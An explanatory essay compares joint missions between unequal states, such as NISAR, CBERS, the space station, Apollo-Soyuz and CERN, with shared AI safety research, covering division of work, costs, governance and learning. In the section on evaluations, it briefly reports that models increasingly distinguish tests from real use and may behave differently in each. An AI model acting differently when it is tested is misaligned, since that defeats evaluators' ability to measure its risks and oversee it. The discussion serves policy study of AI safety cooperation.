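# Joint scientific missions between unequal states as models for shared AI safety research

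## What joint missions between unequal states are, and why AI safety researchers look at them

NISAR is an Earth-observing satellite that carries two radars working at different wavelengths. NASA, the American space agency, built one, and ISRO, the Indian Space Research Organisation, built the other. According to NASA's *NISAR Spacecraft Overview*, each radar is self-contained until it sends its signal to a shared antenna reflector, a 12-metre dish of gold-plated wire mesh. The United States supplied the dish, while India supplied the body of the satellite, which powers and steers both radars, and the rocket that put it into orbit on 30 July 2025. The public has had access to data from both radars since 20 July 2026, as NASA announced in *US-India Satellite Delivers Data, Reveals ‘Hummingbird’ in Antarctica* (2026).

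In a joint mission, two or more states each supply a part that the project cannot work without. For the US-Indian radar satellite, India supplies the satellite body and the rocket, without which the American radar could not reach orbit, and the United States supplies the dish that focuses the Indian radar's beam. Some international projects look similar but don't meet this definition. The Global Precipitation Measurement mission, which measures rain and snow from orbit, is mainly the work of NASA and the Japanese space agency, but France, India and others launched their own satellites as part of it, according to *NASA's International Partnerships* (2016), a survey by the NASA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. Without one of those extra satellites, the network would measure less rain but would still work.

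Some joint missions are older than NISAR. Brazil and China agreed in 1988 to build satellites that would monitor their land and natural resources. Their programme, CBERS (China-Brazil Earth Resources Satellite), had launched six by December 2019, according to Santos (2023) in *The CBERS program and the search for space autonomy*. The International Space Station is a laboratory in orbit that the United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and the European Space Agency (ESA) built and run together, with crews aboard since November 2000. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, dates from 1954. Teams from many countries built the detectors at its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider. These building-sized instruments record what comes out when particles collide. Physicists note in *Science4Peace* (2025), a plea against political restrictions on research, that the teams often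 come from countries with tense relations. Smile, the newest science satellite that Europe and China have worked on together, studies how the stream of particles from the Sun affects Earth's magnetic surroundings. ESA and the Chinese Academy of Sciences started it in 2015, according to Xinhua's *Chinese-European joint satellite SMILE releases first science images, data* (2026), and it began science work in September 2026, as ESA announced in *Science begins for Smile* (2026).

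### Money, technology and trust

Partners are unequal when they differ widely in money, technical skill or access to the key technology. In practice, any of these differences can exist without the others and without political distrust, though people often assume they go together.

The difference in spending is the easiest to measure. *Quick Facts*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that led the American half of NISAR, puts NASA's investment at 1.1589 billion dollars and ISRO's at 7.88 billion rupees, or about 90 million dollars at the mid-2025 exchange rate, a ratio of roughly thirteen to one. The ratio exaggerates the difference in work done, since engineers and rockets cost less in India, and it doesn't show whether either agency could have flown the mission without the other.

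A state that is short of money can still provide skills and access that a joint mission depends on. Russia joined the space station partnership in the 1990s, when its economy was in deep trouble, yet it supplied the service, control and docking modules and the vehicles for crew and cargo. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the station could not function without them.

CBERS is a more complicated case. *Brasil-China 20 Anos de Cooperação Espacial* (de Oliveira, 2009) describes a 1988 plan in which China would pay 70 percent of the cost of about 150 million dollars and Brazil 30 percent, with a design that started from a Chinese satellite, the ZY-1. So Brazil was the junior partner in both money and satellite building. But INPE, Brazil's space research institute, had been receiving and processing satellite images since the early 1970s, and most of its engineers had doctorates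 from American or European universities and knew how NASA and ESA organised their work. Their Chinese colleagues followed other procedures and were keen to learn the Western ones. China and Brazil later shared CBERS-3 and CBERS-4 equally, as Earthzine's *Developing Nations Join Forces to Make Earth Observation a Reality* recounts.

Political trust depends on the particular pair of states, and neither wealth nor technical skill guarantees it. Since 2011, US law has barred NASA from spending its budget on bilateral work with China unless a project passes a special certification. In 2016, NASA had more than 750 active international agreements, but its Inspector General counted only one with China, which by then had its own rockets, satellites and astronauts. ESA, by contrast, had started planning the Smile mission with China in 2015.

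These differences call for different remedies. A partner short of money can contribute hardware or launches instead, and one short of skill can take a simpler part and learn on the job, as Brazil did. Neither remedy resolves distrust, so partners who distrust each other need rules about who may inspect what.

### Models, testers and who has which

The AI technology that owners guard most closely is a modern model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it, for instance by retraining it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Most leading American companies keep their weights secret and let customers use the model over the internet. Other developers publish theirs and cannot take them back afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026)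 estimates that the best of these "open-weight" models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, depending on the ability.

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might ask the model a series of questions about pathogens, or present it with a deliberately vulnerable computer system and record whether it breaks in. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report also finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently in each. This weakens the comparison with satellites, because a magnetometer does not change its behaviour when someone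 calibrates it.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. One well-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the ones they preferred. The technique also made models perform better, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses it as its example of safety work with this side effect. Such gains in performance give a government one reason to hesitate before sharing safety work with a rival.

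An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, though it may have a different name, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists such institutes, or similar bodies, in the United States, Japan, the European Union, Canada, France and Singapore. China has no official national institute, but researchers have identified five Chinese institutions that together do similar work.

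Many more countries have people who can test a leading AI model than have one of their own. A few companies in the United States and China hold the strongest models. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Kenya, Chile and Rwanda, nominated experts to the panel that advises the *International AI Safety Report*, but very few of those countries have a developer near the frontier. AI use is also uneven, with over half the population using it in some countries and probably less than 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

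The inequalities of the space missions also exist in AI safety research, but in different combinations. Britain has money, skilled testers and the US government's trust, but the strongest models its institute tests belong to American companies. China has strong models and skilled testers but lacks the US government's trust. Kenya can offer local knowledge and languages that the big developers handle badly, but it lacks money and a strong model of its own.

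NASA could promise India a radar because it owned the radar. An American AI safety institute, by contrast, owns none of the leading AI models, so any government that wants to bring one to a joint test must first persuade or compel a company to provide it.

### Why rivals cooperate at all

Discussions of international work on AI safety tend to use one word for very different activities. Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, then pursue those goals independently and in parallel, and they collaborate when they pursue a shared goal jointly. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards the common good but set up no joint effort to act on it.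 For collaboration, they cite a joint testing exercise by the American and British institutes. The distinction is useful, although they acknowledge that scholars do not agree on how to use these words.

A joint mission is a collaboration in which the partners depend on each other. The American and British institutes have their own staff and tests, so if either had dropped out of the exercise, the other would have lost a second opinion but could still have run its experiment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the possibility that institutes will specialise, with one concentrating on how models work inside and another on biological risks. They would then need each other much as ISRO needed NASA's dish.

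The closest ties between the United States and China are among scholars. Researchers in the two countries work together more than those of any other pair of countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety research, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less. Their presidents first discussed AI in 2023, officials held one dialogue dedicated to it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

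Bucknall and colleagues find several reasons in the historical record for a state to work on sensitive technology with another that it distrusts. One is to reduce a risk that no state can manage alone. In the early 1960s, by their account, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing the design made sense only because Americans were safer if Soviet warheads could not go off by mistake, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons themselves. Another reason is to reduce uncertainty. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so that each could see roughly what the others were doing. A third reason is that some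 projects cost more than any one state will pay, such as the space station and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that rival powers are building together. ITER also shows that such projects can face long delays, since it is nine years behind schedule.

These three reasons differ in strength for AI. Pooling costs matters little to the leading developers, who have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres and do not need a partner's money. It matters much more to the institutes that test AI, since a small country's institute cannot cover every risk by itself. Shared risk is the strongest reason, because published weights and the harm people do with them cross borders freely. The Singapore Consensus, whose more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of American and Chinese companies, concludes that research on managing AI's risks is often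 an area of mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. It adds that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage. That is too optimistic for some alignment work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Weaker partners often also want to depend less on others, a motive the Bucknall list leaves out. Renato Archer, Brazil's first minister of science and technology, turned to China because he wanted an alternative to dependence on the United States and Europe in space. Brazil's foreign minister Celso Amorim wrote in his preface to de Oliveira's history that with the first CBERS launch in 1999, the country went from "a mere user" of satellite images to an owner of the system. States that have testers but no leading model may likewise see joint AI work as a way to check for themselves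 what a model can do, instead of relying on what others tell them.

There are good reasons to doubt that any of this carries over to AI safety. Governments have no agreed idea of safe AI comparable to physicists' shared understanding of a magnetic field. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) contrasts the approach of Canada, the United States, Britain and the European Union, which rests on rights and democratic values, with China's, which defines risk more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. The same piece notes that this difference had not kept China away from the AI safety summits. Testing whether a model can design a pathogen also requires much less agreement on values than testing whether its answers are acceptable. Precedents from other fields have disappointed before. Scholars of AI governance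 have drawn on CERN and the international agencies for atomic energy, civil aviation and climate science, and most of those who studied the atomic energy agency stress how far nuclear technology differs from AI, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

But those agencies mostly inspect, set standards or review evidence. Joint missions address a narrower problem: how parties that withhold things from each other can still run one instrument together. A serious test of an AI model's dangerous biological abilities needs the model, which a company guards, and a set of questions, which a government may have good reason to keep secret. The test has to be run without either side handing over what it is protecting. The engineers who put an American and an Indian radar behind one dish faced a similar problem.

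Agencies and laboratories that ran joint projects all had to settle who would build what, who would pay, who would decide, who would see the data, who could see the technology inside another partner's part, and what would happen if a partner walked out or the others shut it out. By the end of the 1960s, NASA had standing rules on some of these questions, among them that each side pays for its own contribution and that scientific results go to researchers of all the nations involved. Other agencies and laboratories answered differently.

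## How the work is divided

Space agencies working on a joint mission usually divide the machine into parts, give each part to one partner, and agree in detail on what happens where two parts meet. They rarely form a single team that shares every drawing and designs the whole machine together. Engineers call the agreed boundary between two parts an interface. A wall socket is an everyday example. The electricity company and the kettle maker have to agree on the shape of the plug, the voltage and the largest current, but neither needs to know how the other's equipment works inside.

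Engineers divide the work in four steps, and the first is choosing where to split the hardware between the two teams. They look for places where few things cross from one side to the other, because both teams have to agree on every crossing, hold it fixed for years and test it. Splitting a camera between its lenses and its light sensor would be a bad choice, because the two must line up to within a few thousandths of a millimetre and neither team could change anything without asking the other. A split between the camera and the satellite that carries it is much better, since little crosses there except bolts, power, commands, images and heat.

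The engineers then record the boundary's sizes, forces, voltages, data formats and temperature limits in a document that neither side may change alone. Each team builds its own part and tests it at home before the teams join the parts and test the whole. ESA and NASA worked this way on Spacelab, a laboratory flown in the cargo bay of the Space Shuttle under a partnership dating from 1973. Teams built its modules, trusses and platforms at different sites and put them together on the ground before launch, an approach that the NASA Office of Inspector General calls "plug-and-play".

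When partners divide the work at an interface, each can use its own suppliers and procedures and keep the inside of its part private. But the interface document covers only the interactions the engineers anticipated. They tend to discover the others late, when the parts are joined.

### Paying in hardware

An in-kind contribution is hardware, staff or services that a partner provides instead of cash. Both countries contributed this way to Helios, an early American-German mission to study the Sun. Germany built two probes, and the United States provided the two rockets and several of the experiments.

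NASA drew up its standing rules at the end of the 1960s because its foreign projects were multiplying. Besides paying for their own contributions and sharing the scientific results, partners had to follow four other principles, according to the Inspector General:

- They work through a designated government body.
- They agree on one project at a time.
- Each project has to benefit both sides and be scientifically valid.
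- They exchange no technical or managerial expertise.

The ban on exchanging expertise and the rule that no money changes hands both depend on good interfaces. Without a clear boundary between the two sides' parts, the partners could not tell who should pay for what, and engineers could not finish their own part without learning a great deal about the other side's. The ban on exchanging money is also practical because each parliament pays its own engineers and companies, and the partners never have to agree on what a rocket or a radar is worth.

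NASA's policy directive *Initiation and Development of International Cooperation in Space and Aeronautics Programs* (1999, revalidated on 25 November 2025) contains its current rules. NASA generally cooperates without an exchange of funds, and each partner pays for its own commitments, "although the respective investment need not be equivalent", which makes the rule usable between unequal partners. NASA staff who propose a project should also consider what the other partner can manage scientifically, technically and financially, so they can fit the work to that partner.

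The word "generally" allows exceptions. A foreign body may reimburse NASA, and NASA may buy goods or services abroad, as it did when it paid Russia to carry American astronauts to the space station. The directive no longer bans exchanging expertise. It requires NASA to prevent the "unwarranted transfer of technology" under American export law, though the government can approve transfers.

### NISAR part by part

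NISAR is a good test of these rules because the two agencies differed so much financially and because almost every part has a clear owner. The table combines accounts from NASA's *About the NISAR Satellite*, ISRO's *NISAR* (2025) and JPL's *NISAR Press Kit*.

| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | L-band, 24 cm wavelength | S-band, about 10 cm wavelength |
| Antenna and structure | 12-metre reflector, 9-metre boom, octagonal frame that holds both radars | satellite body |
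| Power | unit that converts the supply for American equipment | solar arrays and battery |
| Data | solid-state recorder, radio link to NASA's ground stations | radio link to ISRO's ground stations |
| Navigation | GPS receivers | sensors, reaction wheels and thrusters |
| Launch and operations | plans for orbit changes and radar use | rocket, launch site, sending of commands |

The most important division is between the two radars, which share only the reflector. Each has its own array of antenna elements, 24 for the American radar and 48 for the Indian one. Because the radars don't depend on each other's electronics, ISRO could develop and test its radar in India while JPL developed and tested its own in California.

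The American equipment also connects to the Indian satellite body at a few well-defined points. The octagonal frame attaches to the body. The Indian power system runs at 70 volts, and an American unit converts this to the 28 volts that JPL's engineering equipment needs. One American device, the payload data system, handles all communication between NASA's systems and the satellite body, so ISRO did not need a separate agreement for each American box. The GPS receivers send a timing pulse once a second to the satellite and both radars.

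JPL mounted both the American and the Indian radar on the frame, tested them and delivered the combined structure to ISRO. ISRO then joined it to the satellite body in Bengaluru and tested the complete satellite. Each agency therefore had to trust the other with its finished hardware, though neither had to hand over the design.

This division also let the partners pursue different goals with the same satellite. NASA planned at least three years of L-band radar observations to meet its global science requirements. ISRO wanted five years from the S-band radar, which it uses to study subjects of particular interest to India, such as coastlines, ocean winds and the country's geology.

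The work is much harder to separate once the satellite is in orbit, because the satellite can point in only one direction at a time and both radars share one supply of fuel and power. The two teams therefore develop the commands together and send them through ISRO's control centre in Bengaluru. A project director at ISRO and a project manager at JPL jointly manage the mission, and a joint science team guides what it observes.

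### What each side spent

Shortly before the launch, Wendy Edelstein, NISAR's deputy project manager at JPL, called the mission "a 50-50 partnership", according to NDTV's *Earth Imaging Satellite NISAR Exposes NASA's Weaknesses, ISRO's Strengths*. That is a fair description of how much the two agencies depended on each other, but they split the cost very unequally.

According to JPL's figures, NASA's spending was nearly 13 times ISRO's at the exchange rate on launch day, about 87 rupees to the dollar. India's share was about 7 percent of the total. Both sums include development and mission operations, and India's also includes the launch.

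The ratio of NASA's costs to ISRO's used to be much smaller. In a reply written after the mission's steering group first met in July 2015, ISRO gave its cost as 7.88 billion rupees and expected JPL's to be about 808 million dollars, or about seven to one at the exchange rates of the time. The list of parts each side was to supply hardly changed afterwards, but the ratio nearly doubled because NASA's costs grew by more than 40 percent and the rupee lost about a quarter of its value against the dollar.

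The Indian figure also calls for some caution. It is exactly the same in 2025 as in the early estimate, so it looks more like an approved budget than a final account. By February 2023, ISRO had spent 4.694 billion rupees on the satellite, excluding the launch, according to The Statesman's *NASA and ISRO have jointly manufactured earth science satellite NISAR*. Even if ISRO's final cost were twice the published budget, NASA would still have spent more than six times as much.

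The rule against exchanging funds protected India when American costs rose. NASA had to find the extra money, and India's contribution did not change. If the two countries had agreed to split the total by percentage, India would have owed more because of American overruns that its space agency could neither predict nor control.

### The reflector goes back to California

One partner's delays could still hold up the other, even though they had separated the work. NISAR was due to launch in the spring of 2024, but when engineers tested the assembled satellite in a thermal vacuum chamber, which imitates the heat and cold of space, some temperatures were higher than they expected. Gerald Bawden, the mission's programme scientist at NASA, explained in SpaceNews' *NISAR planned to launch in March 2025 after antenna repairs* (2024) that the problem was in the American reflector. The reflector travels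 folded and opens about two and a half weeks after launch. While folded, it would get hotter than its designers had assumed, and the heat could have interfered with its opening.

To repair the reflector, technicians only had to put strips of reflective tape on some black rods. But it was so large and complex that the agencies sent it to a specialised facility in California, where it arrived in spring 2024. NASA tested it there and flew it back to Bengaluru in a C-130 cargo plane, which left on 15 October and arrived a week later.

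By then, the Sun's position meant that if the satellite launched between early October 2024 and early February 2025, it would pass in and out of the Earth's shadow, and the temperature swings could affect the opening of the reflector. ISRO also needed the launch pad for a navigation satellite first, and then six to eight weeks to refurbish the pad. The agencies aimed for March 2025, reviewed the date again, and launched on 30 July.

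The tape delayed NISAR by more than a year, but the mission was already about three years behind when the reflector problem was found. In its early reply, ISRO had expected a launch in 2021.

A fully joint team might have made the same mistake, since the engineers had misjudged the temperature of a single American part. But the division of work made the mistake harder to fix, because ISRO had the complete satellite in its own building and the facility that could treat the reflector was on the other side of the world. NASA repaired its own part, as the rules require, while ISRO put a nearly finished satellite into storage. Under the no-funds rule, each partner covers the cost of its own errors, but the delays affect both.

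### A docking system designed by rivals

India and the United States were on good terms when they built NISAR. The Apollo-Soyuz Test Project, in which an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in July 1975, was a much harder test of the same method. A docking system has to catch a moving spacecraft, absorb the shock, pull the two ships together and hold an airtight seal so that crews can pass between them. The two countries' engineers had different languages, traditions and working methods, and both governments worried about national security.

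The main decisions date from a meeting in Moscow in November and December 1971, according to Apollo Explorer's copy of *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the project. Caldwell Johnson, a NASA designer, brought a film of a working model. It had hydraulic shock absorbers and a ring with four finger-like guides that would slot between the guides on the other ship. His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Syromyatnikov, had been working for a year on a variation of the same idea, with three guides and electromechanical shock absorbers.

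The Americans wanted eight hydraulic absorbers to share the load, because they expected that if one failed, it would most likely leak and collapse on impact. The Soviet engineers wanted as few pairs as possible, because an electromechanical absorber was more likely to jam and their planned energy-absorbing device would not work with eight.

The engineers started from the Soviet design. Johnson's explanation was that the Americans had invested little in their own proposal, while the Soviet side had invested a lot. The engineers worked through the system piece by piece and decided how much each piece needed to match. The guides had to fit between one another, so both countries used three solid guides of the same shape. The latches that first caught the other ship followed the American design, and the heavier ones that locked the two ships together followed the Soviet design. The shock absorbers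 only had to absorb the force of docking, so each country could build them as it liked, and the Americans kept their hydraulic ones.

Existing hardware also limited the choices. The Soviet engineers could not make the docking system wider than 1.3 metres without redesigning the protective cover on their rocket and retesting its aerodynamics. The Americans had hoped for a larger tunnel between the ships but accepted the smaller size.

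The teams recorded the agreed boundary in Interacting Equipment Documents. W. L. Swan, an engineer at Rockwell, the company that built the American half, describes them in *Apollo-Soyuz Test Project Docking System* (1976). Each document was in English and Russian and used metric units, and people from both countries checked the technical content and the translation. Dimensions and forces caused little trouble, but terms such as "surface finish" and "dry lubricant" took more discussion because the two countries' engineers used them differently.

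The partners jointly tested anything that affected the interface, and each tested everything else alone. They tried out two-fifths-scale models in Moscow, airtight seals in California and full-size hardware on a moving simulator in Houston. Before the flight, they practised docking and undocking the actual flight units in Moscow. The two countries had built what Swan calls two distinctly different sets of hardware, and both worked normally in orbit. The ships docked twice, once with Apollo as the active partner and once with Soyuz in that role.

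The engineers also avoided a diplomatic problem by making the docking system androgynous. Either half could play the active or the passive role, so neither superpower's ship had to be the one that only received the other. Historian Andrew Jenks argues in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace* that the engineers knew their task had political as well as mechanical goals.

The Apollo-Soyuz engineers could not keep their knowledge completely separate. Johnson came home convinced that they would never finish the design by letter or by meeting every two or three months. He wanted the main designers to meet often and informally, with the authority to decide on the spot. He also considered giving each country sole responsibility for certain parts of the interface, but thought that dividing up the parts would take as long as designing them. Each side also needed drawings and performance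 analyses from the other to understand what it was connecting to. Engineers can keep the systems behind an interface private, but they have to design the interface together, which takes a lot of contact between people with the same expertise.

### CBERS and the partner who wanted more

The American and Soviet engineers were equally skilled. In the CBERS programme, Brazil began as the junior partner and set out to gain a larger role, so the division of work changed with each generation of satellites.

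*Brazilian-Chinese Space Cooperation* (1996), by the Brazilian space lawyer José Monserrat Filho, traces the agreements between the two countries. Under the 1988 plan, Brazil's 30 percent share of the cost was 45 million dollars. Two thirds of the joint budget was for developing and assembling two satellites, and the rest was for two Chinese rockets. If one side did more or less than its share, the two would settle the difference in money, materials, goods or services. According to eoPortal's *CBERS-1 and 2 (China-Brazil Earth Resources Satellite)*, China built the main camera, with a resolution of about 20 metres, and the infrared scanner. Brazil built a camera with a much wider field of view and lower resolution, along with equipment for collecting data from environmental stations on the ground.

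The percentages did not hold for long. By 1995, Brazil had invested about 64 million dollars and planned to spend another 33.5 million by 1999, plus about 35 million for items such as its camera and ground stations. The total is almost three times the original 45 million, though the ground stations make the comparison inexact. The partners had not formally agreed on a new estimate to replace the one from 1988.

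Brazil had also fallen badly behind. Its government stopped providing the money it had promised, and the project almost halted between 1990 and 1992. Brazil's managers used the pause to ask for more. They wanted the agreement to name technology transfer as one of the programme's aims, and they wanted to assemble and test the second satellite at INPE in Brazil, with engineers from both countries. They also asked for a larger role in tracking and controlling the satellites. China accepted all of this, although Brazil was the partner in default. Monserrat Filho thinks the Chinese government chose to wait for Brazil to change its mind because demanding compensation would have risked losing the project.

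The equal split on CBERS-3 and CBERS-4 dates from December 1995, when Brazil's funding had resumed and the two governments agreed to study the satellites on that basis. Monserrat Filho takes this as a sign of the confidence they had built by then. Brazil's policy suggests another reason. Its space officials wanted joint development rather than technical assistance, and a larger share of the work was the way to get it.

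Brazil's larger share brought harder work. CBERS-4 carried two Brazilian cameras and two Chinese ones, according to eoPortal's *CBERS-3 and 4 (China-Brazil Earth Resources Satellite)* (2012). One of the Brazilian cameras, MUX, has a resolution of 20 metres, about the same as the main camera that China had built for the first satellites. The partners postponed the launch of CBERS-3 several times over at least three years, mainly because of development delays. They lost the satellite in December 2013 when its Chinese rocket malfunctioned, and CBERS-4 reached orbit a year later.

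Brazil and China have kept their shares equal. Each is to invest 51 million dollars in CBERS-6, which is due to launch in 2028, according to Ibrachina's *Programa espacial Brasil-China é o projeto de cooperação mais longevo do mundo*.

### Does the weaker partner learn anything?

A rule against exchanging expertise can keep the weaker partner weak, and to some extent it did so on NISAR. The California company Astro Aerospace built the reflector, and India received it as a finished product. ISRO's engineers learned how to attach and use it, but under this division of work they had no reason to learn how to make one. If India wants another, it will have to develop or buy it.

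ISRO learned from the part of NISAR it had to build itself. Both of the satellite's radars use a new technique called SweepSAR, in which the radar lights up a wide strip of ground at once and then moves its receiving beam across the strip to catch the returning echoes. ISRO's Space Applications Centre developed one of the two radars, along with the software that turns its signals into images.

CBERS offers stronger evidence of learning because it ran long enough for Brazil to take over work that others had done. Brazil relied on foreign firms for the optics of its first wide-field camera. For the second generation, the Brazilian company Opto Eletrônica designed and developed the MUX camera, a type that China had previously supplied. Brazil then built Amazonia 1, which the World Meteorological Organization describes as the first satellite designed, produced and tested entirely in the country.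 Araujo (2023) concludes that the alliance with China has generally helped Brazilian industry build its skills.

Some of this learning might have happened without China, since INPE was already a capable institute before the programme began and Brazil paid its own companies to develop the cameras. The work on the cameras also ran far over its original budget and schedule. Furtado and Costa Filho (2003), who studied what the Brazilian suppliers learned from the first satellites, call the programme a landmark in INPE's effort to build up the industry, but they also describe the difficulties it faced. A later evaluation from UNICAMP, a university in the state of São Paulo, lists some of the obstacles in Brazil: low demand for high technology, weak links between research institutes and companies, and little investment in innovation by the companies themselves. Skills that a few suppliers gain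 on a satellite don't spread far under those conditions.

The Brazilian case suggests that partners learn mostly from the work they are responsible for. China agreed to make technology transfer an aim of the programme, but in December 1995 the two governments agreed that neither would get access to items the other had developed unless the other consented. Brazil's clearest gain, the MUX camera, came from taking on a harder part and paying for the mistakes. Engineers from the two countries were meant to learn side by side only in the assembly hall at INPE, and Brazil got that only because it asked.

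The same applies to a country that joins a shared test of an AI model because it wants to judge such models for itself. If it only translates questions that others have written, it will learn about translation. To learn how to evaluate a model, it needs responsibility for a part of the test that it could get wrong.

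## Who pays, who decides and who gets to use the result

States that plan a joint mission can decide separately how to divide its cost, control and benefits. India paid about 7 percent of the cost of NISAR but runs the satellite jointly with the United States and uses it for its own research. In a company, by contrast, someone who owns 7 percent of the shares usually has 7 percent of the votes and collects 7 percent of the dividends.

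A partner's contribution is the money or hardware it provides. Its vote is its power over common decisions, even where no formal vote is held. Its use is the share of the finished machine, or of what the machine produces, that it may take for its own purposes. On the International Space Station, a partner's contribution determines what it may use, and the United States makes the final decision on many matters. At CERN, member states pay according to their national income and have one vote each, and no state has a quota of the results.

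### Earning a share of the space station

Fifteen governments signed the International Space Station's main agreement in January 1998. They count as five partners because the eleven European states act as one through the European Space Agency. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces the full text. Under the agreement, the United States leads overall management. Each partner pays for what it has promised to supply and earns the right to use the station by supplying parts of it.

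What a partner earns depends on the kind of part. If it builds a laboratory, it keeps the use of that laboratory, except for a fixed portion. That portion goes to the partners who supply the infrastructure, such as power and robotic equipment, that every laboratory needs. The exact numbers are in memoranda between NASA and each of the other agencies, including the one with ESA, NASA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998). NASA and ESA recorded these utilisation shares there, a utilisation share being the fraction of a shared facility's capacity that a partner may use:

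| Partner | Laboratory space | Power and crew time for research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.7 percent of its own laboratories and 46.7 percent of the European and Japanese ones | 76.6 percent |
| Japan | 51 percent of its own laboratory | 12.8 percent |
| Europe | 51 percent of its own laboratory | 8.3 percent |
| Canada | 2.3 percent of the American, European and Japanese laboratories | 2.3 percent |
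| Russia | all of its own laboratories | all the power it supplies, and its own crew time |

Europe keeps 51 percent of a laboratory that it designed and paid for, and gives 46.7 percent to NASA and 2.3 percent to Canada. In exchange, it gets the electricity and other services that keep the laboratory running, plus 8.3 percent of what remains for research. Suppose the astronauts outside the Russian group have 100 hours a week left for experiments after maintaining the station. The United States gets 76.6 of those hours, Japan 12.8, Europe 8.3 and Canada 2.3. With about half the laboratory but so little astronaut time, European scientists have good reason to choose experiments that run by themselves, or to trade some of their space for time.

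The partners negotiated these percentages, taking account of the infrastructure each one supplied. The American share includes credit for NASA's work in managing the programme and fitting the pieces together.

The same four percentages apply to the common running costs, which include the control centre in Houston and the flights that carry crew and food. Canada owes 2.3 percent of these costs, which matches its share of the use. Europe had to start sharing the costs, and gained the right to use the station, once the partners had attached its laboratory and checked that it worked.

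### The Russian part of the station

The other partners signed an agreement in 1988 and invited Russia to join in December 1993. Russia had its own rockets, crew capsules and long experience of keeping people in orbit. It stayed out of the percentage split and instead keeps all the laboratory space and power it provides, apart from some agreed exchanges. It also pays to run its own modules.

The partners divided crew time on the same principle. While the station had a crew of three, NASA and Russia each received half of the time left for research. For a planned crew of seven, Russia was to have the time of three people, and the other partners would divide the time of the remaining four according to their percentages.

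Russia runs its research almost as if its segment were a separate station. The two segments still depend on each other to stay in orbit, and the control centres in Houston and Moscow coordinate steering and emergency response. Partners can therefore depend entirely on each other for safety while keeping their scientific programmes separate.

### Two modules for one launch

The partners agreed to exchange as little money as possible and to settle debts through services or barter where they could. Any partner may barter or sell part of its utilisation share.

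Europe's largest barter was for the launch of its own laboratory, Columbus. The memorandum with NASA required ESA to arrange the launch and to design Columbus to fit the American Space Shuttle. In exchange for the launch, ESA agreed to supply NASA with laboratory equipment and two connecting modules, Node 2 and Node 3, rather than pay cash. ESA built the structure of Node 2 and fitted it out with systems that NASA supplied. For Node 3, ESA bought nearly all the systems itself. Shuttles delivered Node 2 in 2007, Columbus in 2008 and Node 3 in 2010.

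ESA had good reasons to trade two modules and a set of equipment for one launch, though that may look like a lot to give. European industry was already building similar pressurised hulls, and ESA could spend the money on its own companies instead of sending it to the United States. NASA got two modules it needed without asking Congress to buy them. But taxpayers on either side cannot easily check whether the deal was fair, because the agencies exchanged things that had no market price.

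ESA covered much of its share of the running costs in a similar way, with five cargo flights to the station between 2008 and 2014. The flights delivered supplies and fuel and raised the station's orbit when it sank.

### When the station partners disagree

Each of the five agencies has a representative on the Multilateral Coordination Board, which oversees how the partners run and use the International Space Station. NASA's representative chairs the board. Two panels below it, each with one member per partner, make the longer-term plans and refer disagreements they can't resolve to the board. The board aims for consensus, but if its members can't reach it in time, the chair may decide alone.

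The chair's power covers only technical and programme questions, so the partners have to settle mainly political disputes through formal consultations. The board also cannot change the rights that the memoranda give each partner. If Canada plans experiments that fit within its 2.3 percent share and don't interfere with the other partners, they approve them automatically.

A partner can also refuse to change its own module while it appeals a NASA decision, even though NASA can decide for the station as a whole. Suppose that while the partners were building the station, the NASA official who chaired its design board had ordered a change to the European laboratory that ESA thought was a mistake. ESA could have appealed to a committee that the two agencies chaired together. Until the committee settled the matter, ESA could have left its laboratory as it was, and NASA could have gone ahead with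 the change on its own side.

If a non-partner state, or a company based in one, wants to use a laboratory, the agreement calls for consensus among all the partners. A small partner such as Canada can therefore object just as the United States can. But any partner that wants to add something new to the station needs American agreement.

Funding is the weakest part of the arrangement. Each partner's financial duties depend on its parliament providing the funds, and the partner promises only its best efforts to obtain them. A partner that runs short must notify and consult the others, but they cannot force it to pay.

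### One vote per member at CERN

CERN's members pay cash into a common budget, and CERN builds and runs the accelerators. No member owns a separate part of the laboratory. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member's payment depends on its average net national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. The Council, where every member state has a seat, can cap any state's share and reduce a poor state's payment.

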